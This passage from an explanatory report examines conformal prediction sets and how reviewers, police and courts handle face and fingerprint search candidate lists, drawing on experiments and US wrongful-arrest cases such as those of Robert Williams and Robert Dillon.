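| **Prediction set** | Cow parsley | Cow parsley, hemlock, wild carrot |

The method works because, when all ten results are put in order, a new photograph of the same kind as the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In eight of those places its result is no higher than the cut-off, so the set has an eight in ten chance of including the right species. That chance is the same even if the app's probabilities are poor, although poor probabilities make the sets longer.

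### What the coverage rate does not promise

The 80% is an average over many photographs. If two-thirds of users' photographs are clear, the app could reach 80% by being right about 95% of the clear ones and 50% of the blurred ones. The rate therefore doesn't mean that the blurred plant has an 80% chance of being one of the three species listed. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) makes this mistake when it describes a 95% set of two diseases as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn against this reading and compare it to a common misreading of confidence intervals.

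The 80% is also an average over all the sets of calibration photographs the developers might have chosen. An app's true coverage would typically be about 12 percentage points above or below the target with nine photographs, and about 1 point with 999. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may rely on calibration sets that are too small, because the usual guarantee holds for a set of any size.

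A police force could use the same method to set the length of a candidate list. It would run test searches for people known to be in the gallery, then choose a threshold that 90% of the correct matches reach. With the bell curves assumed for record D, that threshold is about 0.52. A stranger would reach it about once in nine searches of a gallery of 100, while over 1,100 strangers would reach it in every search of a gallery of a million.

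A better algorithm would produce much shorter lists, but the 90% would still apply only to searches for people who are in the gallery. It would also apply only if the test photographs resembled those in real cases, which is hard to arrange for surveillance images.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the right label may be one the system has never seen. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) addresses another, which is how to limit false matches in one-to-one comparison.

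### Whether people choose better from these sets

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion expressed in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a proper name referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers told people how often the list contained the right answer, but did not show the model's scores or ranking.

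On all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown the top three answers. The last column gives the size of this advantage in standard deviations of individual accuracy.

| Task | Right answer in top three | Right answer in prediction set | Average length of set | Advantage of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
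| Proper names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

The sets may have helped because they were shorter on average, or because people could judge the model's uncertainty from their length. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but the benefit did not come from the sets containing the right answer more often. When the researchers used slightly longer sets in the emotion task, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently save time.

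People benefited most when the prediction set contained a single answer, which is in effect a verdict. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw only the model's top answer, so they can't show that prediction sets were better than an ordinary verdict. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people who saw a prediction set were.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), about 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs had added blur, snow or frost, which were absent from the images used for calibration. The study compared labelling with no predictions, with the model's top answer and its score, with its top ten answers and their scores, and with a prediction set without scores.

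Overall accuracy was 41% without predictions, and 63%, 64% and 66% with the three displays. These similar averages hide large differences between kinds of photograph:

| Photographs | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, sets averaging 8 labels | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
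| Altered, hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The sets did better on hard altered photographs largely because they grew long enough to include the right label. They included it for 90% of those photographs, while the top ten included it for 60% in the third row and 20% in the fourth. The model's top answer was wrong for every photograph in the third row. People who saw that answer were right 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people who saw no predictions.

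Longer lists were also less helpful. For the photographs in the last row, people without predictions reached 52.2%, so a set of about 91 labels did not measurably help them. On hard ordinary photographs, accuracy with prediction sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 51 labels instead of 8. When people with prediction sets mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

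Neither experiment used faces or fingerprints, and the correct label for every picture was among the options. In an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez, cited by Zhang and colleagues, people did better when they had to choose from the prediction set. Requiring this would be dangerous in a police search, where reviewers must always be able to reject every candidate.

### Different uses of the same set

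Suppose three people each take a blurred photo of the same plant, and the app lists cow parsley, hemlock and wild carrot. The first person already thought it was wild carrot and takes the list as confirmation. The second uses the list to decide which plants to look up. The third wants to eat the plant but leaves it alone because the list includes hemlock, which is poisonous.

Hullman and colleagues call the first use verifying and the second constraining, and some participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment described using the sets in each way. The third person is guarding against the worst possibility on the list. Hullman and colleagues discuss an earlier mathematical proof that this is the best strategy for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants protection against the worst case. Other users have no single best strategy, because the set doesn't show which of its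 members are more likely.

Well-calibrated probabilities would be more useful to an ideal user than the set, which retains only some of their information (Blackwell's "garbling"). Sets can still be useful in practice because neural networks' probabilities are often badly calibrated, and correcting them for many possible answers can take more data than developers have.

Using a candidate list to verify a suspicion is risky in an investigation, because a detective who already suspects someone may see that person's name on a long list and feel more certain than the list justifies. The more strangers the search would also have listed, the less the name should count as evidence.

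### Rare species and difficult groups

A good average can hide very poor coverage of rare answers. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied photographs of 1,081 plant species from the identification app Pl@ntNet. They compared several ways of building sets with a target coverage of 90%:

| Method | Average length of set | Species with coverage below 50% |
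|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One cut-off after adjusting for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

The first method reaches its target mainly by doing well on common plants. The second produces enormous sets because it almost always includes the many species with too few photographs to calibrate a cut-off. The third divides each species' probability by its share of the training photographs. By Bayes' rule, this removes the species' base rate and leaves a measure of how well the photograph fits the species. Rare plants are then more likely to be included, and the sets grow by only one species on average.

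Ding and colleagues tested these methods with simulated users. One kind always recognised the right plant if it was in the set, and the other guessed at random. Real users would fall between the two, and how much a longer set would help them depends on how well they can tell the listed plants apart.

Equal coverage may not produce equal results for different groups of people. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports an experiment in which people used prediction sets. Giving every group the same coverage made the sets longer for groups that were harder for the model to classify, and longer sets are harder to use. If a police force did the same with candidate lists, the lists for a group whose members its algorithm confused more often would contain more innocent people.

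Medical studies from 2026 show why prediction sets are attractive and why they are hard to check. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the sets contained the right label in 79.7% of the cancer cases where the model's top answer was wrong, but no doctors used them. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested sets designed to limit severe errors on three kinds of medical image. It could certify a severe-error rate of 5% for two kinds but could not certify 1% for any, because there were too few severe cases. Even with no errors, it takes about 300 cases to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%.

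### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

Another approach is to show reviewers the same candidates but hide the algorithm's scores and ranking. In *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, Caroline Gibb and John Riemen of the Dutch police describe examiners who typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates from each search. Gibb and Riemen propose removing the scores and shuffling the candidates before examiners compare them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* recommends the same for face searches, along with hiding criminal records and other biographical details.

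Shuffling the candidate list removes the reason to accept a weaker resemblance at the top. Reviewers can still get tired or careless towards the end, but the resulting errors no longer all affect the algorithm's lower-ranked candidates.

The main objection to hiding the ranking is that it carries information. An algorithm that usually puts the right person first can save a reviewer time, and without its ranking reviewers might also miss matches. How much time they lose depends on how much of the list the laboratory checks. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 fingerprint searches with ten candidates each where, as before, the true print is on 220 of the lists and ranks first on 209 of those. Examiners are assumed to recognise the true print when they reach it and then stop.

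| Laboratory's rule | Comparisons, ranked | Comparisons, shuffled | True prints found, ranked | True prints found, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the list until a print matches | 8,075 | 9,010 | 220 | 220 |
| Check only the first print shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 209 | 22 |

Shuffling the candidate list adds only about 12% to the work of a laboratory that checks whole lists, because the laboratory spends most of its effort on lists that don't contain the true print. A laboratory that checks only the top candidates has to shorten the list before shuffling it.

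The evidence is less clear on whether shuffling makes examiners miss more matches. Dror and Wertheim got conflicting results when they reordered lists, and their examiners still saw scores and believed they were doing ordinary casework. Examiners who knew the order was random might check the whole list more evenly. An agency could measure the effect on missed matches by giving its examiners ranked and openly shuffled versions of lists with known answers.

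Even a small increase in misses would matter. Gibb and Riemen calculate that for an agency with 10,000 marks a year, a difference of three percentage points in an algorithm's accuracy determines whether 300 people are recognised or missed. That assumes everyone who left a mark is in the database. If only 22% were, the same difference would affect 66 people, which is still serious if some of them are violent offenders.

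Hiding a criminal record has a stronger justification than hiding a rank, because a record can sway reviewers but is no evidence that two faces match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent counterargument that knowing the context of a case makes examiners more accurate. It also describes Bill Thompson's reply, a model in which the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to require less resemblance for a match.

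The investigation can still use all of this information if the reviewer reports how strongly the faces or prints match, and an investigator then reads that report and considers the suspect's record.

### Judging first and seeing the machine's answer later

*Linear sequential unmasking* controls when an examiner sees potentially biasing information. The examiner studies the crime scene evidence and records what it shows before seeing anything from a suspect. This procedure addresses an error in the Mayfield case, where an examiner changed his reading of the Madrid print after studying Mayfield's. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that error.

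An expanded version covers other information too. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, it orders information so that examiners begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Stewart and Kukucka suggest applying it to face searches. The reviewer would judge the candidates without scores and record a decision. The system would then reveal the scores, and the reviewer could change the decision but would have to document the change.

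*The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), a University of Adelaide thesis, tested whether people are less likely to be misled by a wrong verdict if they judge first. In one group, 74 people judged each pair of faces, saw a verdict from an aid that was right 95% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The thesis compared them with 74 people from an earlier experiment who saw the verdict while making their first judgement.

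People who judged each pair before seeing the aid's answer were about as accurate with the aid as those who did not. When the aid was wrong, those who had judged first were right 64.5% of the time and the others 68.2%, so there was no sign that judging first gave the expected protection against the aid's errors. The comparison is weak because the groups came from separate experiments and the aid was wrong on only four pairs. People also judged single pairs, so the result may not hold for ranked candidate lists.

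The first judgments still showed that people switched to the aid's answer in 14% of the cases where it was wrong, which final answers alone could not have shown. Stewart and Kukucka similarly say that their proposal might not prevent bias but would show when a reviewer changed their opinion after seeing a score. Reviewers would have to make two decisions for every search, and those who expect to see the scores anyway may put little effort into the first.

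### Adding people who cannot be guilty

Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding known innocents to candidate lists, such as people who died before the crime but look like the person in the probe image. These fillers would expose some wrong picks, as they do in a police line-up.

The reviewer with a 5% chance of accepting each look-alike wrongly accepts somebody from 34% of lists of eight. If the agency adds eight equally convincing fillers, that figure rises to 56%, but half of those picks will be fillers, so the share of searches that end in a wrong pick of a real candidate falls from 34% to 28%. The agency can also use the filler picks to estimate how many mistakes it can't see, because it should expect about one wrong pick of a real candidate for each filler picked.

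This estimate works only if the fillers look as much like the probe as the real candidates do. The real candidates are the closest faces in a gallery that may hold millions. With the bell curves used earlier, the closest stranger among a million people should score about 0.72, but the closest among 10,000 dead people only about 0.60. Reviewers would rarely pick such fillers, so the agency would wrongly conclude that its reviewers made few mistakes. The added faces also take time to check and make it more likely that a reviewer overlooks the right person.

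The use of fillers in database searches is still a proposal. Stewart and Kukucka borrow two other ideas from eyewitness research: reminding reviewers that the right person may not be on the list, and showing them one candidate at a time. Both should discourage reviewers from simply choosing the closest face, and both require few resources.

### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

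Many laboratories ask a second examiner to verify an identification. This check protects against error only to the extent that the second examiner judges independently. In one study that Stewart and Kukucka cite, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites another study, in which examiners tended to abandon a correct match after hearing that it was a known mistake.

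Gibb and Riemen describe how a verifier can be influenced by casual remarks from the first examiner, such as that a case is an easy identification or that a detective needs a name before lunch. A junior verifier may also hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. In *blind verification*, the verifier doesn't know the first examiner's answer. The Dutch fingerprint system has double-blind verification built into its workflow, according to *Digital capture of fingerprints in a disaster victim identification setting*.

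If a laboratory sends only its identifications for verification, the second examiner knows that the first one found a match, even if the first answer is hidden. To prevent this, the laboratory has to include comparisons that ended in other answers. Adding one for every identification doubles the number of verifications. The extra comparisons would also give the laboratory a chance to catch matches that the first examiner missed.

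Blind review works less well when a look-alike would fool most people. In Koehler and Liu's test, 28% of answers on the harder pair of look-alikes were false matches, so an independent second examiner of similar ability would repeat the mistake 28% of the time. Hicklin and colleagues found no repeated false matches in their much larger test, so second opinions may do better on typical search results. Those examiners judged single pairs, and neither test compared blind with ordinary verification.

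### Choosing and training reviewers

Of these ways to improve reviewers' judgment, choosing people by tested ability has the best evidence from candidate lists. Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting police super-recognisers*, gave three online face tests to 1,600 employees of an Australian police force. Only 15 scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the normal average on all three. A looser rule, which required only an average score that high, selected 54 people, including the original 15.

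Some of those selected then took new tests, including the lists of eight passport photographs that White and colleagues used. The 11 who met the strict rule were right on 73.4% of lists. The 38 who met the weaker rule, including those 11, were right on 65.4%. Because these were new tests, the results can't simply reflect good luck in the original selection. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven people with exceptional ability scored 76% on the same kind of list, compared with 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students.

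Selection therefore improves accuracy far more than most display changes have, but the best group still made mistakes on about a quarter of the lists. Fewer than 1% of the police employees met the strict rule, so a force would have to test many people to staff even a small unit.

People with exceptional face-recognition ability, known as super-recognisers, may also express their opinions differently from trained examiners. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), examiners used all of a seven-point scale, while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. A detective who has no record of how often a super-recogniser's most confident answers are right could give those answers too much weight.

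Training is a less reliable way to improve judgment. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits for face comparison as small and inconsistent, and note that experience can improve accuracy only if people learn whether their decisions were correct. An agency could provide that feedback by mixing searches with known answers into ordinary work. This would also show reviewers more true matches than they normally see, which might counteract the tendency to miss matches when they are rare. The agency would have to keep reviewers from accepting matches too readily, for example by including plenty of lists without the right person.

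### Combining judgments by formula

In most of the experiments described so far, the person sees the machine's answer and decides how much weight to give it. Instead, the person and the algorithm can judge the same pair separately, and a formula can put both answers on one scale and combine them. If an examiner gives a pair +1 on a scale from −3 (different people) to +3 (same person), and the algorithm's rescaled score is −2, the average is −0.5, which slightly favours "different people".

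Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested this approach with face examiners, other professional reviewers, super-recognisers, students and several algorithms. David White, one of the researchers, reports in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* that individual accuracy varied greatly in every group, but averaging several people's answers produced near-perfect results. Combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm produced perfect accuracy, which neither achieved alone.

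The test had only 20 pairs of faces, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the combination never fails. The test also measured accuracy by how well the answers ranked matching pairs above non-matching ones, which doesn't establish where an agency should set its threshold.

Averaging a person's judgment with an algorithm's works best when the two are about equally good. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment, the aid was much better than the participants who saw both verdicts and scores. The table compares these participants' results with what two formulas could achieve if people's errors were independent of the aid's.

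| Method | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.63 |
| Person who sees the aid's answer | 2.52 |
| Aid alone | 3.96 |
| Formula with equal weights | 3.95 |
| Formula with the best weights | 4.28 |

Combining the person's and the aid's judgments with equal weights does no better than the aid alone, because the aid is so much stronger. The best formula weights each source in proportion to its sensitivity, so the aid counts about 2.4 times as much as the person. Real gains would be smaller than those in the table, because the person's and the aid's errors are not fully independent. But either formula should do far better than people who saw the aid's answer and decided for themselves.

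An agency needs tests with suitable images and known answers to choose how much weight to give the reviewer and the algorithm. The right weights change when the agency updates its algorithm or searches with poorer images. The reviewer may have little to add on good photographs, where the best algorithms now make very few errors, but might deserve more weight on a blurred still.

Phillips and colleagues tested pairs, so a formula for combining reviewers' ratings with the algorithm's scores on candidate lists would need its own calibration. Everyone on a list already has a high score, which makes the score less useful for picking out the right person than it is for judging random pairs. The reviewer would also have to rate every candidate without seeing scores or ranks. Otherwise the rating would partly reflect the algorithm's output, and the formula would count that output twice.

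*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) proposes combining the choices of several people who each select from the same prediction set. In a police search, the group would also need a way to agree that none of the candidates is the right person.

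## How a candidate becomes a suspect

A detective who asks for a face search may never see the candidate list. A reviewer picks one person from it and sends the detective a short report, so the detective knows only what the reviewer wrote down. The detective may then show that person's photograph to a witness and describe the search result and the witness's response in an application for an arrest warrant. The judge who decides whether to approve the arrest knows only what the detective wrote in the application.

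The best evidence of what information is lost as a candidate becomes a suspect comes from lawsuits over wrongful arrests in the United States. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represents several of the people arrested and has published many of the court papers. Its complaints are one side's allegations, although they quote police documents at length. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence, and in one case the examiner who ran the search testified under oath.

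### Ninth on one list and absent from another

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later, a Detroit detective requested a face search with stills from the shop's security camera, and the Michigan State Police ran it. Jennifer Coulson, the examiner who took the request, described the search in a deposition that the ACLU (2023) published.

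Coulson cropped another person out of one still and submitted the image to three algorithms. Two of them, from NEC and Rank One, searched Michigan's database of driver's licence photographs, mugshots and a few other images. The third searched the FBI's database. The Michigan algorithms always returned either 243 photographs or none, and the FBI's returned either 50 or none. Coulson received 243 from NEC, 243 from Rank One and none from the FBI.

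A licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, ranked ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's.

Coulson testified that she normally compares the probe with about 25 candidates if the probe is clear and up to 150 if it is poor. She could not remember how many she compared that day, or whether she continued after reaching Williams. She could see the order of the candidates and the score directly below each photograph, but said she doesn't look at the scores. She chose Williams because of similarities in his nose, mouth, ears, cheeks and facial hair. A search selects people for their resemblance to the probe, so an examiner should expect many similarities in an innocent candidate too.

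Coulson also knew that NEC's algorithm had not listed Williams. She did nothing with that information, and no protocol required her to, but it was evidence in his favour. Suppose that, with a still this poor, NEC's algorithm would fail to list the real thief 20% of the time and a look-alike whom Rank One had listed 80% of the time. Williams's absence would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which divides the odds that he was the thief by four. These percentages are invented, and the real ratio could be closer to 1. Someone who saw only Rank One's result could not have made any such correction.

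The matched photograph held a similar clue. Williams's lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that it came from an expired licence, and that his newer licence photograph, also on file with the state, did not come up as a likely match. Coulson testified that she had not checked whether the licence was current.

She then emailed her report for review to a more senior colleague, who agreed with it. The colleague did not receive the two lists or Coulson's notes on the comparison, so although she could judge whether Williams looked like the man in the still, she could not judge how many other people did.

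Detroit police received the same report. According to the ACLU, it included no score and no other candidates. It carried a warning in capital letters that it was an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not amount to probable cause (the reasonable grounds US police need for an arrest). Coulson explained that a lead is someone the police should look into further. Nobody from the Detroit police contacted her with questions.

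### From a lead to a "hit"

The detective who took over the case in May 2019 put Williams's current licence photograph in an array with photographs of five other people. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the detective tried and failed to show the array to shop staff, and the company did not want to make its employees appear in court. He instead showed the array to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on the video.

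Another detective had already told the consultant that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the six photographs with a still she had brought with her and picked Williams. In effect, she repeated Coulson's comparison, using images from the same camera and far fewer candidates.

Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief whom Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, criticised both decisions. In *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023), he wrote that a face search cannot be the sole basis for asking an eyewitness to make an identification, and that police should not tell witnesses that a search has already identified a suspect. The second principle fits Howard and colleagues' experiment, in which people more readily called two faces a match if the pair was already labelled as one.

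The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. In it, he wrote that face recognition "came back with a hit" for Williams and that the consultant had picked him from an array. According to the ACLU, the request did not disclose that the consultant was not an eyewitness, that the still was blurred or that the licence was out of date.

| Stage | How the result appeared | What the next reader could not see |
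|---|---|---|
| Search | Two lists of 243 photographs, with Williams ninth on one | – |
| Lead report | One name, marked as a lead only | His rank and score, the other candidates, his absence from NEC's list |
| Photo array | Williams picked from six photographs | That the witness had seen only the video and knew of the "match" |
| Warrant request | A "hit" and a witness's identification | The warning on the lead report, the quality of the still |

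A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019. Police arrested Williams in his driveway in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in jail. When officers showed him a still of the thief, he held it beside his face. According to his lawyers, the officers realised he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest.

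The biggest loss of information came early, when Coulson's office reduced 486 results to one name. But its report still described Williams as a lead. The detective introduced the word "hit", and a magistrate reading that word could not have known that an algorithm had ranked eight photographs above Williams's.

### A "93% match"

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the security footage with a phone as it played on a screen. The investigating officer sent images to other agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search. The investigator wrote in their notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon", a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

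A "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the footage. His lawyers allege in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the software returned a list of possible matches. They believe the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates there were, how the others scored or how much the poor images weakened the result. They also believe the sergeant's email did not describe the result as only a lead.

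Michigan's report on Williams had left out the score but kept the warning. If Dillon's lawyers are right, the Jacksonville email gave the score without the warning. That was probably more misleading, because "93%" looks like a complete answer, while a detective who receives a name with no score at least knows that something is missing.

The investigator soon had several reasons to doubt it:

- The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer.
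- Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose.
- Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

The plate-reader evidence alone proved little, because Dillon could have travelled in another car. The manager's description was much stronger evidence, since few people regularly visit a McDonald's 300 miles from home. According to the ACLU, the investigator left all three facts out of the warrant application.

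The application did repeat the sentence about the 93% match. It added that the manager had picked Dillon from an array, and that he was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading this would have seen two identifications that supported each other.

Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge that October, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas sheriff among defendants in lawsuit over wrongful AI identification*. His lawyer had shown that he was at work on the day of the incident, as Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports.

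Dillon's original complaint, filed in June 2026, said that the search had used FACES, a face recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff's office runs and many Florida agencies share. It named the sheriff as a defendant. The amended complaint of 13 July no longer does, and it does not identify the system that the sergeant searched. More than two and a half years after the search, Dillon's lawyers could not state publicly which algorithm had produced the 93%, and nobody can work out what the number meant without knowing that.

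### Why the photo array repeats the search

When a tip or a stolen item leads police to an innocent suspect, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the offender than the fillers in the array do. A witness who guesses will therefore usually pick a filler.

A face search removes that protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the offender. Dillon's lawyers add that because police choose fillers who resemble the suspect, the fillers will usually look less like the offender than the suspect does.

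The similarity scores used earlier give a rough idea of the gap. The closest stranger in a gallery of a million should score about 0.72 against the probe. Suppose police find a filler who scores 0.50 against that stranger. If the filler has no other connection with the offender, he should score only about 0.4 against the probe on average. Witnesses probably notice some of the same differences, although they don't judge faces the way an algorithm does.

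The table shows how this changes the value of a witness's choice. Suppose a witness picks the suspect 60% of the time when the suspect is the offender, and picks somebody 60% of the time when the offender is not in the array. If all six people in an array without the offender resemble him equally, the witness picks the suspect 10% of the time. If the suspect came from a face search and looks much more like the offender than the fillers do, the figure might be 45%. The last row starts from the 4.5% chance calculated earlier for a candidate from a gallery of a million.

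| | Suspect found by other means | Suspect found by face search |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks him if he is the offender | 60% | 60% |
| Witness picks him if he is innocent | 10% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio of the pick | 6 | 1.3 |
| Chance that he is the offender after the pick | 22% | 6% |

The witness may be equally confident in both columns. The manager who picked Dillon wrote that she was "100% percent sure". A detective who treats that pick as independent confirmation counts the same resemblance twice.

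The ACLU argues that such an identification "merely repeats" the search. That is almost true of the security consultant in Detroit, who had seen only the video. The claim is too strong for a witness who saw the offender in person, because that witness may remember details that the camera missed and could reject the candidate. The manager in Jacksonville Beach had seen the regular customer several times, so her memory could have cleared Dillon, but more than two months had passed and she picked him.

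According to the ACLU, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo array in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. These cases show that an array can fail to catch a mistaken search result, but they don't show how often this happens, because when a witness rejects a look-alike, the police may drop him without anyone outside the investigation hearing about it.

An experiment could replace the assumed figure in the table with a measured one. Researchers would show people a staged crime, search a large gallery that did not include the actor, and build one array around the top candidate and another around an innocent person chosen only for fitting a description of the actor. The difference in how often witnesses picked these two people would measure the harm done by the search. The experiment could also test arrays whose fillers came from the same candidate list, so that all six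 people looked like the actor. Police could use such fillers only if they knew them to be innocent.

A police officer's own comparison has the same weakness. An officer confirmed the search's wrong result by eye in two of the cases the ACLU lists, those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, who spent ten days in jail, and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland.

### From "suggested" to "recognized"

A search result can reach the police without any record of how it was produced. In December 2019, a woman used forged cheques to withdraw about $17,000 from a SunTrust bank in Maryland. The bank's investigator posted photographs of her on CrimeDex, a website where police and corporate investigators exchange information about suspects. Somebody replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma.

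The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports how the investigator described this tip. In March 2020, he told police in Montgomery County that a respondent had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that the woman was Williams. He also wrote to them that comparing arrest photographs with the bank's stills had "resulted in the identification of Williams". About a week later, he told police in two neighbouring counties that the woman "was recognized" as Williams, without mentioning face recognition.

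It is still unclear who ran the search, so the police had no list, score or rank to examine.

All three counties charged Williams in 2020. Officers relied on the investigator's identification and their own comparison of the photographs, and two of the counties also cited her past convictions for cheque fraud. If the search compared the stills with arrest photographs, as the investigator's wording suggests, nearly everyone it could have returned had an arrest record, so those convictions were weaker support than they seemed. Convictions for a similar crime are still some evidence, but they may also have made officers more inclined to see a match, as a criminal record did for participants in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment.

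The incident reports and charging documents do not mention any attempt to find out where Williams was at the time or whether she had any connection with Maryland. Montgomery County police knew about the face search but did not disclose it when they applied for charges. Three police departments had all started from the same anonymous tip, but to an outsider they appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently.

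Police arrested Williams in June 2021. In a recorded interview, she said she had never been to Maryland before they brought her there, offered to take a polygraph test, and named relatives who could provide an alibi. An officer told her, "It's very obvious it's you." She spent six months in jail before the charges were dismissed and did not learn for years that face recognition had been involved. By then, the deadline for a lawsuit had passed. In 2026, the ACLU asked the three departments to apologize and change their policies.

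A 2025 Washington Post investigation found that her experience was not unusual. Police often used face recognition without telling the accused or their lawyers, and some departments arrested people, without any other evidence, whom the software had wrongly identified. Defence lawyers who don't know about a search can't challenge the quality of the still or ask who else was on the list.

### The police reply

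Police departments generally answer that they had other evidence. In 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car that turned out to be stolen. The sheriff's office there, which had also run the search for Dillon, used face recognition to look for the seller, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match". Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

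The sheriff's office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said it was wrong to assume that the search had decided the arrest. In 2025, the sheriff had said he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. But Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* found only one other investigative step in Richardson's case, a photo array shown to the buyer and his brother. If a search returned Richardson because he resembled the seller, the two men's answers were not independent of that search, and asking a second person did not solve the problem.

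Police in Fargo, North Dakota, gave a similar reply after the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother they suspected of bank fraud. She had never been to North Dakota. Officers arrested her in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, and she spent nearly six months in jail. Unable to pay her bills, she lost her home, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Fargo department said it had taken further investigative steps "independent of AI" before it sought charges. That description could include an officer comparing two photographs by eye, so it doesn't establish whether the steps supported the identification.

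In Maryland, Anne Arundel County police said they corroborate every outside tip and that an independent judicial officer reviews all charges. But a judicial officer can consider only what the application contains. The applications in the cases of Robert Williams, Kimberlee Williams and Dillon left out facts that would have weakened the identifications.

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. The department defended the facial recognition software and blamed the photo lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The lineup did fail, but it could fail in that way only because a facial recognition search had supplied a look-alike.

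A search is rarely the only evidence in the file, as police say, but the rest is often other people's opinions about the same resemblance. Evidence corroborates a search only if it would probably have been different for a look-alike. Work records, phone locations, payment details and scars meet that standard. In Dillon's case, the man police were looking for had apparently ordered his food in advance, so McDonald's may have had his name or payment details. Dillon's lawyers believe that police never asked for them.

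### The right face and the wrong man

A search can also identify the person in a photograph correctly and still lead to the arrest of an innocent man. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a case that became public a few months after Dillon sued. A dating app user sent two photographs to an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the photographs through FACES and arrested the man they showed, a 38-year-old supermarket manager. A sex offender had copied them from the manager's Facebook page.

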